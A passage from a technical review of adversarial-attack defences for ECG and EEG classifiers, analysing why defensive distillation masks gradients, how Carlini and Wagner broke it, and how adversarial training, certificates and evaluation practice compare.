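| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed at $T = 20$, going from 99.51% to 99.05% on digits and from 80.95% to 81.39% on photographs. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) later reported a similar result for FGSM, the one-step attack, whose success rate on digits fell from 88.03% without distillation to under 1.5% at $T = 100$.

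The results at $T = 1$ look suspicious in hindsight. Distillation at that temperature gave the digit network almost no protection and made the photograph network slightly easier to attack than its undefended version. The protection therefore came from raising the temperature, with little or no help from the soft labels.

A factor of $1/T$ would shrink gradients a hundredfold at $T = 100$, but Papernot and colleagues measured reductions by factors of up to $10^{30}$. At $T = 100$, 7,908 of the 10,000 test photographs had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 without distillation. Smoothing is unlikely to explain a change that large, although they took it as evidence of a smoother network.

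### What happens at deployment

If the softmax divides every logit by a temperature of 20 during training, the logits must be 20 times larger to produce the same probabilities, and training makes them grow accordingly. When step four sets $T$ to 1, the logits stay large but the softmax no longer scales them down.

If an ordinary network classifies recordings as atrial fibrillation or normal, and the logit for atrial fibrillation is larger by 2 on a recording of atrial fibrillation, the network gives that class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. The gradient of the loss with respect to the signal is then the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by a factor of size $1 - 0.88 = 0.12$, which is large enough for an attacker to use.

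A network trained at $T = 20$ has a gap of about 40 for the same recording. During training the softmax divides this gap by 20, so the probability is still 0.88. At deployment the probability becomes $1/(1+e^{-40})$, which differs from 1 by about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The factor in the gradient falls from 0.12 to $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The softmax has saturated, meaning its output is so close to 1 that it hardly responds to changes in the logits.

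Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart just below 1. The computer therefore rounds the probability to exactly 1, and the factor calculated from it is exactly 0. Careful programming can preserve a factor of $4 \times 10^{-18}$, but at $T = 100$ the gap is 200 and the factor is about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive 32-bit number.

The rounding matters because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. A tiny gradient works as well as a large one, but a gradient rounded to zero has no sign, so the attack leaves the signal unchanged.

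This scaling doesn't make the recording harder to misclassify, because the label depends on which logit is larger, and multiplying both by 20 doesn't change that. Suppose a perturbation lowers the gap in the ordinary network from 2 to −1. The same perturbation lowers the gap in the scaled network from 40 to −20. Both networks now label the recording normal, and the scaled one does so with almost complete confidence. Its probability curve is flat on both sides of the decision boundary but 20 times steeper at the boundary, so scaling makes the network less smooth.

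Measurements suggest that a real distilled network is roughly, though not exactly, a scaled copy. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the logits for each digit image. These sums averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$, about 83 times larger.

Papernot and colleagues' own figures also show the saturation. They averaged the network's confidence over all test photographs, counting wrong predictions as zero, so the average could not exceed the accuracy. At $T = 20$ the average was 81.06% and the accuracy was 81.39%, so the network's confidence in its correct predictions must have averaged more than 99%.

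Gradient masking means making gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the data. Wiyatno and colleagues list several other cases, including an early form of adversarial training and a group of defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Other researchers circumvented those defences shortly after they were accepted.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

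Carlini and Wagner needed only small changes to the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which reduces the gap in the example above from 40 back to 2 and restores the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing which pixel to change. Against a digit network distilled at $T = 100$, the modified attack produced the target label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

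The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network and needed to change slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Even so, the result is no evidence that distillation made the network safer.

The attacker does not even need to know $T$, because any divisor that brings the logits back to an ordinary size will do. He can also skip the softmax altogether. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) described attacks that search for a small perturbation while reducing

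$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which that label's logit should exceed the others. The formula contains only logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. The attack has three versions, which limit the number of changed pixels, the overall size of the perturbation, or the largest change to any pixel. Against networks distilled at $T = 100$, all three succeeded on every image tested, for both digits and photographs.

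They then repeated the temperature experiment on digits, with networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. The original attack's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But with the new attack, the average perturbation needed to change the label barely correlated with temperature (−0.05). A higher temperature made the original attack fail more often without moving the images further from the decision boundary.

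### Aiming at a particular wrong label

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, showed that a targeted version of FGSM also gets past defensive distillation. This version lowers the loss for the attacker's chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

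The two-class example shows why this works. With a gap of 40, the loss for the correct label is almost zero and nearly flat. The loss for the label "normal" is $\log(1+e^{40})$, about 40, and it falls by almost exactly 1 for every 1 that the gap falls, so its gradient is intact. Following that gradient also moves the input in the direction the attacker needs, because with two classes, lowering the loss for one label always raises the loss for the other.

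Katzir and Elovici conclude that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks but unsuitable against targeted ones. The protection against untargeted attacks helps little in practice, because an attacker who would accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack on each one and keep the best result. With the four classes of the PhysioNet ECGs, this takes three attempts.

They also argue that no defence can remove the gradients that targeted attacks use without making the network untrainable, because training uses the same gradients to correct mistakes. This is a strong argument against hiding gradients, but a weaker one against adversarial training, which leaves the gradients in place and tries to move the decision boundary instead.

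Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed against distilled networks after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why. Saturation cannot be the reason, since the division undoes it. FGSM takes only one step and was already unreliable for targeted attacks on their undistilled networks, so its failure here is weak evidence that distillation protects a network.

### The reply

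In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method by transferring a perturbation from an undefended network or by using an optimization attack like Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the second failure to gradient masking and proposed a new version to fix both.

The new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network several times on each training image, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and its training labels split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, giving the outlier class more when the logits varied more. An extra term in the loss is meant to handle very small perturbations.

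Papernot and McDaniel tested this on MNIST with a small convolutional network, in an evaluation they called preliminary. Clean accuracy was 97.28%, versus 98.41% for ordinary training. The network correctly classified or flagged a large share of attacked digits when the perturbations were small, but the optimization attack still succeeded within a certain range of settings. Transferred and direct attacks had similar success rates, which suggests that gradient masking was no longer the main reason the network resisted attacks.

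This version has little in common with the original because it drops the high temperature and its labels no longer show which classes are similar. The reply is therefore better evidence for this new defence than for the original.

Papernot and McDaniel still thought the most appealing feature of defensive distillation was that the defender does not have to generate attacked samples. This is an advantage over adversarial training. They also suggested combining the two methods. But training without attacks is only useful if the network then resists them, and at high temperatures the original method mostly made attacks harder to compute.

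### What survives

Soft labels may still act as a mild regulariser, discouraging the network from fitting its training data too closely, but the evidence from images is weak. Clean accuracy on photographs rose by 0.44 percentage points at $T = 20$, a gain that could easily be chance with 10,000 test images, and accuracy on digits fell by about the same amount.

Papernot and colleagues also tried fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for all the others. The attack still succeeded on 86% of digits. Distillation at high temperature did better, more likely because of the temperature than because, as they thought, its labels contain information about which classes resemble each other. Their distilled network at $T = 1$ also had that information, and the attack succeeded on 91% of digits.

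Distillation made transferred attacks somewhat harder. When Carlini and Wagner computed attacks on one ordinary digit network and applied them to another, nearly all worked once the margin $\kappa$ reached 20. Against a network distilled at $T = 100$, the attacks needed a margin of 40. A perturbation that barely fools the first network may therefore fail on the distilled one, but an attacker can choose a larger margin, which requires a larger perturbation.

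Their direct attacks also needed slightly larger perturbations against the distilled networks. On photographs, the average overall size of the perturbation rose from 0.33 to 0.60, where changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum counts as 1. On digits it rose from 1.76 to 2.2. Carlini and Wagner call the added value of distillation marginal. The increase on photographs looks more than marginal, although the perturbations were still very small and a single pair of networks can differ by chance. The temperature experiment also found no trend on digits, so the increase there is hard to attribute to temperature.

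Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a distilled classifier with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network. A defence that only masks gradients may withstand an ordinary PGD attack, but it is likely to fail at least one of these tests.

### Tests on body signals

There is very little evidence of this kind for physiological signals. The only test found of defensive distillation on ECGs, by Shao and colleagues, probably never used a raised temperature. They repeat the argument that a higher $T$ shrinks the gradients, but they say $T$ is 1 unless stated otherwise and give no other value for their distilled baseline. It is less clear whether anyone has tested the method on EEGs, electrical signals from muscles (EMG) or the optical pulse signals that watches record (PPG).

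At $T = 1$ the logits keep their ordinary size and the softmax is not especially likely to saturate, so the ECG test measures the effect of soft labels alone. An ECG network distilled at $T = 20$ or 100 could score much better under the usual PGD and SAP attacks without being any harder to fool.

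## The two defences compared on the same ECG data

Shao and colleagues tested both defences with the same PhysioNet ECG recordings and 13-layer convolutional network. They trained each version five times and averaged the results, because random variation between training runs can change a network's accuracy by several percentage points.

They attacked the test recordings with SAP, using 20 ordinary PGD steps followed by 40 smoothed ones, and separately with 20 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 10. They ran each attack both directly and by transfer from undefended networks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

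| Training | SAP, transferred | SAP, direct | PGD, transferred | PGD, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.6 | 42.6 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 | 75.6 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 | 85.4 | 78.6 |

The ordinary network had the same accuracy in both versions because it is undefended, so an attack computed on an undefended network already targets it directly. All three kinds of network were 86% to 87% accurate on clean data, so nearly all the differences come from the attacks.

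Under transferred SAP, the ordinary network loses about 44 percentage points and the distilled one about 10, so distillation prevents more than three quarters of the damage. Under direct SAP, the distilled network loses about 36 points, and distillation prevents less than a fifth of the damage. Adversarial training prevents about 98% of the damage in the transferred test and 86% in the direct one.

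Adversarial training beat distillation by 30 points under direct SAP. That gap is much too large to be chance, since accuracy varied by only one to three points between training runs with either defence. Distillation's 8-point lead over no defence is less certain. Part of it could be luck, because accuracy across the five ordinary networks had a standard deviation of 7 points.

The distilled network's score of 50.8% under attack overstates its usefulness, because a program that labelled every recording "normal" would score about 49%. Shao and colleagues duplicated recordings from the two rarest classes, which left normal recordings as just under half of the test set. They also report the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's recordings that the network identifies with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. Averaged over the four classes, the F1 score under direct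 SAP is 0.28 with no defence, 0.34 with distillation and 0.65 with adversarial training.

### Why the transferred result is misleading

A network can withstand a transferred attack simply because its weights differ from those the attacker used. For example, the linear classifier from the earlier sections gives a recording of atrial fibrillation a total of 0.25. The worst perturbation of the recording's 300 samples lowers that total by 0.30, which changes the label.

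Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size and also gives this recording a total of 0.25, but a quarter of its weights have the opposite sign. The perturbation computed on the first classifier lowers the second classifier's total at 225 samples and raises it at 75. The total falls by only 0.15, so it stays positive and the label stays correct. An attacker who uses the second classifier's own weights lowers its total by the full 0.30 and changes the label, so the two classifiers are equally fragile even though the transferred perturbation failed on the second.

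Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty, another method in the study, had an accuracy of 76.8% under transferred SAP, the same as distillation, but 42.2% under direct SAP, no better than with no defence. A network can therefore score about 77% in the transferred test without resisting a direct attack any better than an undefended network.

Shao and colleagues had five ordinary networks but do not report the simple control of computing the attack on one and applying it to another. If the second network had also kept about 77% accuracy, distillation would not explain why the distilled network kept that accuracy under a transferred attack.

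Transferred attacks are still worth running. Carlini and Wagner point out that a robust network has to resist them, because otherwise an attacker could create perturbations on a network that is easy to attack and use them against a harder one. But resisting them is only a minimum requirement. The transferred result estimates how the defended network performs against an attacker who has no access to it and does not try to imitate it.

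### Adding attacked signals to distillation

Shao and colleagues also combined the two defences in a method they call adversarial distillation training. The first network trains on an equal mix of clean recordings and copies attacked with SAP, all with their original labels. It then produces soft labels for the clean recordings. The second network trains on the clean recordings and on new attacked copies, computed against that network as it learns. Each attacked copy has the soft label of its clean original, so the second network learns to give the same probabilities with and without the perturbation.

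Two partial versions each use attacked signals in only one stage, and comparing them shows which stage matters more. The figures are percentage accuracy under direct attack.

| Method | Networks trained on attacked signals | SAP | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Neither | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| Partial combination | First | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| Partial combination | Second | 81.5 | 79.8 |
| Full combination | Both | 82.7 | 81.2 |
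| Adversarial training | The only network | 80.4 | 78.6 |

Attacked signals help more in the second stage, probably because, as the team says, the second network is the one that classifies the recordings. If the second network already trains on attacked signals, adding them to the first stage gains only about one more point.

When attacked signals are used only in the first stage, the second network never trains on them, yet it keeps 76.6% accuracy under direct SAP, 26 points more than plain distillation. The soft labels seem to pass on some of the first network's resistance. An adversarially trained network may be less confident about ambiguous recordings, and the second network could learn this lower confidence from the soft labels, but the study does not test this explanation.

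The full combination beats adversarial training by 2.3 points under SAP and 2.6 under PGD, or roughly 25 recordings in a test set of about 1,040. These differences are several times larger than the random variation between training runs. The combination trains two networks for 100 epochs each, while adversarial training trains only one. Without a longer adversarial training run to compare against, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the soft labels. In any case, most of the resistance comes from training on attacked signals.

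The transferred test would not have shown most of this, because adversarial training and the three combined versions all have accuracies between 85.3% and 86.3% under transferred SAP.

### Limits of the comparison

The distilled baseline probably used a temperature of 1, so it did not test defensive distillation in its usual form. Shao and colleagues also describe the results of their combination as "at T=1". When Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled digit networks, they succeeded 82% of the time at $T = 2$ and 7% at $T = 10$. A network distilled at $T = 1$ should therefore have little resistance to a direct attack, which is consistent with the ECG results.

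At a temperature of 20 or 100, gradient masking would probably make direct PGD fail on many recordings, while the transferred attack would still cause errors. Distillation would then score better under the direct attack than under the transferred one, even though the direct attack uses the network's weights and should be stronger. This pattern is a standard sign that the direct attack is not working properly. It does not appear in this study, where the direct attack did more damage than the transferred one to every defended network.

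The attacks may be too weak. Shao and colleagues tried PGD at budgets of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and found that accuracy fell at first and then stopped falling, which they took as a sign of robustness. Accuracy stopped falling at least partly because they used only 20 steps of size 1. No sample could move by more than 20, so raising the budget from 20 to 25 made no difference. Samples that moved up in some steps and down in others moved even less.

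Their printed formula also limits each change relative to the previous step instead of the original signal. With steps of 1, a budget of 5 or more would then never restrict the attack. But accuracy fell as the budget rose, so their code presumably limits the total change from the original signal.

The result for the undefended network raises the same concern. When Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network on the same collection, with the same numbers of SAP steps, its robust accuracy was roughly 23%, compared with 42.6% here. The duplicated recordings may explain some of the difference. A less effective attack could also explain it, in which case the accuracy measured for the defended networks would be too high as well.

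Adversarial training also had an advantage in the main test, which used a longer version of the SAP attack the network had trained on. PGD's perturbations are rougher and lowered accuracy by only another 2 points, which suggests that the protection extends beyond smooth perturbations. But both attacks follow the sign of the gradient of the same loss. An attack that used the logits directly, or that only queried the defended network, would have been a more independent check.

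The study includes the boundary attack, which needs no gradients, but only as a transfer attack. The team produced between 250 and 300 altered recordings on each of the five ordinary networks and gave them to the defended ones. The distilled networks labelled 88.8% of them correctly (standard deviation 4 points) and the adversarially trained networks 90.1% (standard deviation 2 points), a difference too small for this test to separate the two methods.

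Shao and colleagues did not run the boundary attack directly because it starts from a signal that already has the wrong label, so it would always succeed. They could instead have measured how large the perturbation had to be, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, recommends for attacks with no fixed budget. If the attack had ended much further from the original recordings on adversarially trained networks than on distilled ones, that would have been good evidence for adversarial training.

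The test set also overlaps with the training set. To balance the classes, the team copied recordings until they had twice as many of atrial fibrillation and about five times as many of noise. They then put 90% of the data in the training set and 10% in the test set. If they split at random, about 90% of the atrial fibrillation recordings and nearly all the noise recordings in the test set had an identical copy in the training set. Together, these recordings make up roughly a quarter of the test set.

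The overlap raises the scores of all the methods, so it can't explain a 30-point gap, but it could affect smaller differences. Adversarial training uses attacked versions of the overlapping recordings, with the correct labels, so the network may do better on them than on recordings from a new patient. The overlap could distort the F1 scores more than the accuracies because the two duplicated classes make up half of the F1 average.

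### What a convincing test needs

A test has to start by defining the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It also tells them to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks. For an ECG classifier, the limit on changes to the signal needs a physical unit such as microvolts. The results should also report specific errors, such as how many atrial fibrillation recordings the classifier labels "normal" under attack, because overall accuracy does not show them.

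The attack should also be adaptive. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), it has to come after the defence is complete, so any later change to the defence requires a new attack. Carlini and Wagner's attacks would be enough for a network distilled at high temperature. Adversarial training has no comparable weak step to target, so the tester has to try a wider range of attacks, with different losses, longer runs and some gradient-free methods. If the classifier filters the signal first, the attack should go through the filter too.

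Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. A good result is therefore provisional until other people have tried to break the defence.

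The tester should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against both the number of steps and the perturbation budget. A defence that fails after 10 steps is easier to break than one that fails after 100, but neither is robust. PGD can also get stuck at a poor perturbation, so the tester restarts it from other random points within the budget and counts the attack on a recording as successful if any run fools the classifier.

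A real attacker can try both SAP and PGD on the same recording and keep whichever works. The adversarially trained ECG network has 80.4% accuracy under SAP and 78.6% under PGD, about 6 and 8 points below its clean accuracy, but the two attacks may succeed on different recordings. Accuracy against an attacker who used both would therefore be between about 72%, if the attacks never succeeded on the same recording, and 78.6%, if PGD succeeded on every recording where SAP did. The published averages are not enough to place the true figure within this range.

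A single budget can also give the wrong ranking. Researchers usually compare defences for image classifiers by their robust accuracy at one agreed budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for one measure of perturbation size, and 17 defences on the CIFAR-10 photographs moved by at least five places in the ranking. They also note that a high robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

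Their alternative uses attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each signal. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks finds for signal $x$, with $d(x) = 0$ if the network already misclassifies $x$. Robust accuracy at a budget $\epsilon$ is then the share of signals with $d(x) > \epsilon$, so one set of measurements gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. The result is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation.

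Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's compute in forward and backward passes, and gave their groups of attacks between 4,000 and 12,000 passes. The SAP test on ECGs used 60 steps, or about 120 passes per recording. The network is small enough that a much longer attack would be easy to run.

Readers can use the curve to check the attack. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the attack should succeed more often as the budget grows, and accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below once the budget is very large. If accuracy levels off well above that, as in the ECG study, the attack probably needs fixing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that studies often differ in their measures of success, their code for the same attack and the amount of computing they use. These differences may partly explain why Ma and Liang ranked the NSR penalty above adversarial training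 on ECGs while Shao and colleagues found the reverse.

All recordings from one patient should go into either the training set or the test set, because heartbeats from the same person look alike and a network can partly recognise the person instead of the disease. Any duplication to balance the classes should come after the split and only in the training set. A brain-computer interface that each user calibrates can be trained and tested on the same person, because that is how it will be used, but the test data should come from a different recording session.

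Researchers can make checking easier by publishing their code and trained networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions one team that spent five times longer rebuilding published defences than attacking them. With the ECG study's code, a reader could answer the questions about temperature and clipping in minutes.

### A bound that held while the labels changed

A mathematical guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, however skilled the attacker, but it has to guarantee the right property. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested this on EEGNet, a small convolutional network that classifies EEGs, using data from nine people who imagined one of four movements. For each person, the network trained on one recording session and faced PGD attacks on another, with 40 steps, two restarts and five budgets.

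The guarantee, or certificate, uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the network's output can move for a given change in its input. If $z(x)$ is the list of logits for a signal $x$, then every perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\| \le L\epsilon.$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The budget here appears to limit the perturbation's overall size, measured the same way, so its values are not comparable with the ECG budgets, which limit each sample separately. Bindra obtained $L$ by multiplying the limits for each layer.

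The output stayed within this bound for all nine people at every budget. Average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 33.7% at a budget of 0.25, a loss of 25.7 percentage points. Guessing among the four movements gives 25%. At a budget of 1, accuracy was about 3%, so this attack passes the check that the ECG attack failed. Two older EEG classifiers that don't use neural networks lost 33 and 24 points at a budget of 0.25, so the weakness isn't unique to EEGNet.

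There is no contradiction, because the bound limits how far the logits move, while the label depends on which logit is largest. Suppose $L$ is 50 and the budget is 0.25, so the logits can move by at most 12.5. A network gives the correct class a logit of 3 and the next highest class a logit of 0. An attack lowers the first by 2 and raises the second by 2. The logits have moved by $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}$, about 2.8, which is well within the bound, but the wrong class now has a logit of 2 and the correct class a logit of 1, so the label is wrong.

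To protect the label, the bound has to be small compared with the margin, which is the gap between the correct logit and the highest of the others. An attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering one logit and raising the other by the same amount. If each moves by $a$, the total movement is $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and the margin shrinks by $2a$, or $\sqrt{2}$ times the movement. The label is therefore certain to survive if

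$$\text{margin} > \sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon.$$

In the example, the margin is 3, but it would have to exceed 17.7. The size of $L$ alone doesn't measure safety, because dividing all the logits by 20 divides both $L$ and the margin by 20, and the same perturbations still change the label.

Bindra also applied the margin condition, which would guarantee the label, and found that it certified no recordings, even at the smallest budget of 0.05. This makes the main result less surprising than it sounds. A correctly calculated bound on the output always holds, so the fact that it held is no evidence of safety. The audit is a good warning against presenting a bound on the output as a guarantee about the label, but it does not show that a valid guarantee about labels failed.

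EEGNet may still be robust at small budgets, even though no recordings were certified. Multiplying the limits for separate layers assumes that one perturbation can have the worst possible effect on every layer at once, which usually makes $L$ much too large. Bindra acknowledges that this looseness explains part of the gap. An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower limit, so the true figure at a budget of 0.05 could be anywhere between the 0% that the certificate guaranteed and the 53.7% that PGD left. Calculating $L$ only for signals close to real recordings might raise the lower limit, but Bindra says nobody has yet tried this on these networks.

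## What robustness costs in accuracy on ordinary signals

Nearly all the signals a clinical classifier reads will be unattacked. A defence that lowers accuracy on those signals therefore harms patients every day, whether or not an attacker ever appears. The ECG studies compared so far mostly found little or no loss of accuracy, although Ma and Liang's 12-lead network lost 7 percentage points when trained at a larger budget. EEG studies report both clear losses and clear gains.

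### Why the two can conflict

Some features of a signal predict the label well, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training uses these features because they raise accuracy, and robust training has to give them up.

Suppose a recording offers two kinds of evidence for atrial fibrillation. One is a coarse feature, such as irregular spacing between beats, that indicates the right label in 90% of recordings and that no small perturbation can change. The other is a set of 300 voltage samples, each with a mean of +0.1 in atrial fibrillation and −0.1 in a normal rhythm, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single sample is right 54% of the time. The sum of all 300 samples has a mean of +30 in atrial fibrillation and −30 in a normal rhythm, with a standard deviation of about 17, so its sign is right 96% of the time.

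An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move every sample by 0.2 against the correct label. This lowers the average sum for atrial fibrillation from 30 to −30, and a classifier that uses the sum is then right only 4% of the time. A classifier that uses the coarse feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, so choosing it lowers clean accuracy by 6 points and raises robust accuracy by 86 points.

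The conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on the attack budget. At a budget of 0.02, the attack lowers the average of each sample only from 0.1 to 0.08, and the sum still gives the right answer 92% of the time. The fine detail is then the better choice even under attack, so robust training doesn't need to discard it.

More generally, suppose that any two signals with different labels differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in at least one sample. Then no altered signal can be within $\epsilon$ of two originals with different labels, so a rule that gives each altered signal the label of its original would be right on every clean signal and every attacked one. At a budget of 10 microvolts, the condition fails only if two ECGs with different rhythms match to within 20 microvolts at every one of thousands of samples, which is very unlikely unless the rhythm itself is ambiguous.

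This shows only that an accurate and robust rule exists. A network has to learn that rule from a limited number of recordings and may fail, so it can lose accuracy even when the two goals are compatible.

The argument also depends on the fragile features working on new patients. With little training data, a network may learn patterns that fit the training recordings by chance. Robust training that removes those patterns can raise clean accuracy, which helps explain some of the gains below.

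### Why EEG is harder

EEGs with the same label vary widely. Wu (2025), in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, explains that the same person can respond differently to the same stimulus in different sessions, and that different people can respond very differently. A brain-computer interface therefore usually needs calibration, in which each new user supplies some labelled trials, which are short recordings such as the four seconds after a cue to imagine moving a hand.

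Defences developed for images have often lowered clean accuracy on these signals. *PAT* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) attributes this finding to a benchmark by Meng and colleagues that compared several kinds of defence for brain-computer interfaces. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) aligns the signals first to try to avoid this loss.

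The method it uses, Euclidean alignment, needs no labels. Each trial $X_n$ is a table of voltages with one row per electrode and one column per moment. For each person or session, the software computes

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n X_n^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{X}_n = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X_n.$$

The diagonal entries of $\bar{R}$ measure how strong the signal is at each electrode, and the other entries measure how much the signals at each pair of electrodes rise and fall together. Multiplying the trials by $\bar{R}^{-1/2}$ is called whitening. The same matrix computed from the aligned trials $\tilde{X}_n$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every person's trials then have the same average strength and no average correlation between electrodes. Single trials still differ, and the classifier uses those differences.

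With one electrode, alignment divides the signal by that person's typical amplitude. With two, it also changes the balance between them. Suppose each electrode's signal has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The activity they share then has a variance of 1.6, and the activity that differs between them has a variance of 0.4. Alignment divides the shared part by $\sqrt{1.6}$, about 1.26, which shrinks it, and the differing part by $\sqrt{0.4}$, about 0.63, which makes it 1.58 times larger.

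Wu tested alignment on five people who imagined moving the left or right hand. A conventional classifier trained on four of them was 81.6% accurate on the fifth with no labelled trials from that person, and 20 labelled trials raised this only to 84.0%. EEGNet, the small convolutional network from the previous section, did little better than guessing when the signals were not filtered before alignment, but much better when they were first filtered to 8–30 Hz.

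Alignment also has to come before the attack step in training, because otherwise it would rescale the perturbation differently for each person. In the two-electrode example, a perturbation that raises one electrode and lowers the other would grow by 58%, but it would grow by only 12% in a person whose electrodes have a correlation of 0.2. Attacking the aligned signals gives everyone the same perturbation budget on the scale that the network uses. An attacker at the electrodes could still produce any of these perturbations, because alignment is normally reversible, but their size in microvolts would vary between people and electrodes.

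### Training and testing on the same person

Adversarial training on aligned EEGs can improve accuracy on both ordinary and attacked signals when the training and test trials come from the same person. Chen and colleagues tested this with EEGNet on three public datasets of EEGs recorded while people imagined movements. They trained on the first 20% to 60% of each person's trials and tested on later ones. The networks trained without adversarial examples also used aligned signals, so the comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training.

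The table shows percentage accuracy for ordinary training and for adversarial weight perturbation, a variant of adversarial training that also nudges the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update. Accuracy under attack is averaged over direct PGD at 1%, 3% and 5% of each channel's standard deviation.

| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial |
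|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two movements | 74 | 75 | 46 | 63 |
| Four movements | 54 | 57 | 21 | 43 |
| Six movements | 39 | 47 | 6 | 33 |

Plain adversarial training also gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on all three datasets, with and without an attack. In classifying the six movements, it raised clean accuracy from 38.6% to 47.7%.

Scarce data are a likely reason for these gains. The two-movement and six-movement collections have 80 trials per class for each person, so a network trained on 20% of them saw only 16 per class. Adversarial training helped most on the six-movement recordings, which have 64 channels, compared with 15 for the two-movement ones, and so give a network many more chance patterns to fit.

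The budgets were also very small. For a channel with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, the 3% training budget is 0.3 microvolts. On seizure recordings, Chen and colleagues found that every training budget they tried from 1% to 5% improved clean accuracy. For emotion recognition, they lowered the training budget to 1% because the brain's responses are weaker and less stable. These results fit the argument that the loss of accuracy depends on how large the budget is compared with the differences between classes.

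Privacy-preserving adversarial transfer (PAT) adds data augmentation between alignment and the attack by making a copy of each trial with the amplitude scaled up or down by 5%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on the user's own trials, PAT's average clean accuracy was 5.1 points higher than that of plain adversarial training on aligned signals. Its accuracy was 3.7 points higher with random noise and 0.7 points lower under PGD attack.

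A gain of 5 points is surprisingly large for such a small change in amplitude. The copies double the training set, so a network trained for the same number of passes through the data gets twice as many weight updates. Some of the gain may come from this longer training, and a control with exact copies of the trials would have tested that.

PAT can also fine-tune a network trained on other people, using the new user's trials and without giving that user access to anyone else's recordings. With this approach, its average accuracy on clean signals was 69.8%, compared with 66.3% for ordinary fine-tuning from the same kind of starting network. The difference combines the effects of augmentation and adversarial training.

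### Testing on new people

Adversarial training again lowers accuracy on clean signals when the test user supplied none of the training data. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, trained EEGNet on all but one person in a dataset, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for each person. They used Euclidean alignment in every case. Their adversarial training used FGSM at 3% of the signal's standard deviation. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on clean signals, in percent. SAFE is their own method.

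| Task | Ordinary | Adversarial | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | 38.9 | 29.3 | 41.9 |
| Four imagined movements | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| Two imagined movements | 77.5 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| Rare stimulus, healthy users | 80.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Rare stimulus, users with ALS | 70.8 | 69.6 | 71.5 |

Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets. Accuracy in classifying six movements fell by nearly 10 points. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the margin over guessing fell from 22 points for the ordinary network to 13 for the adversarially trained one.

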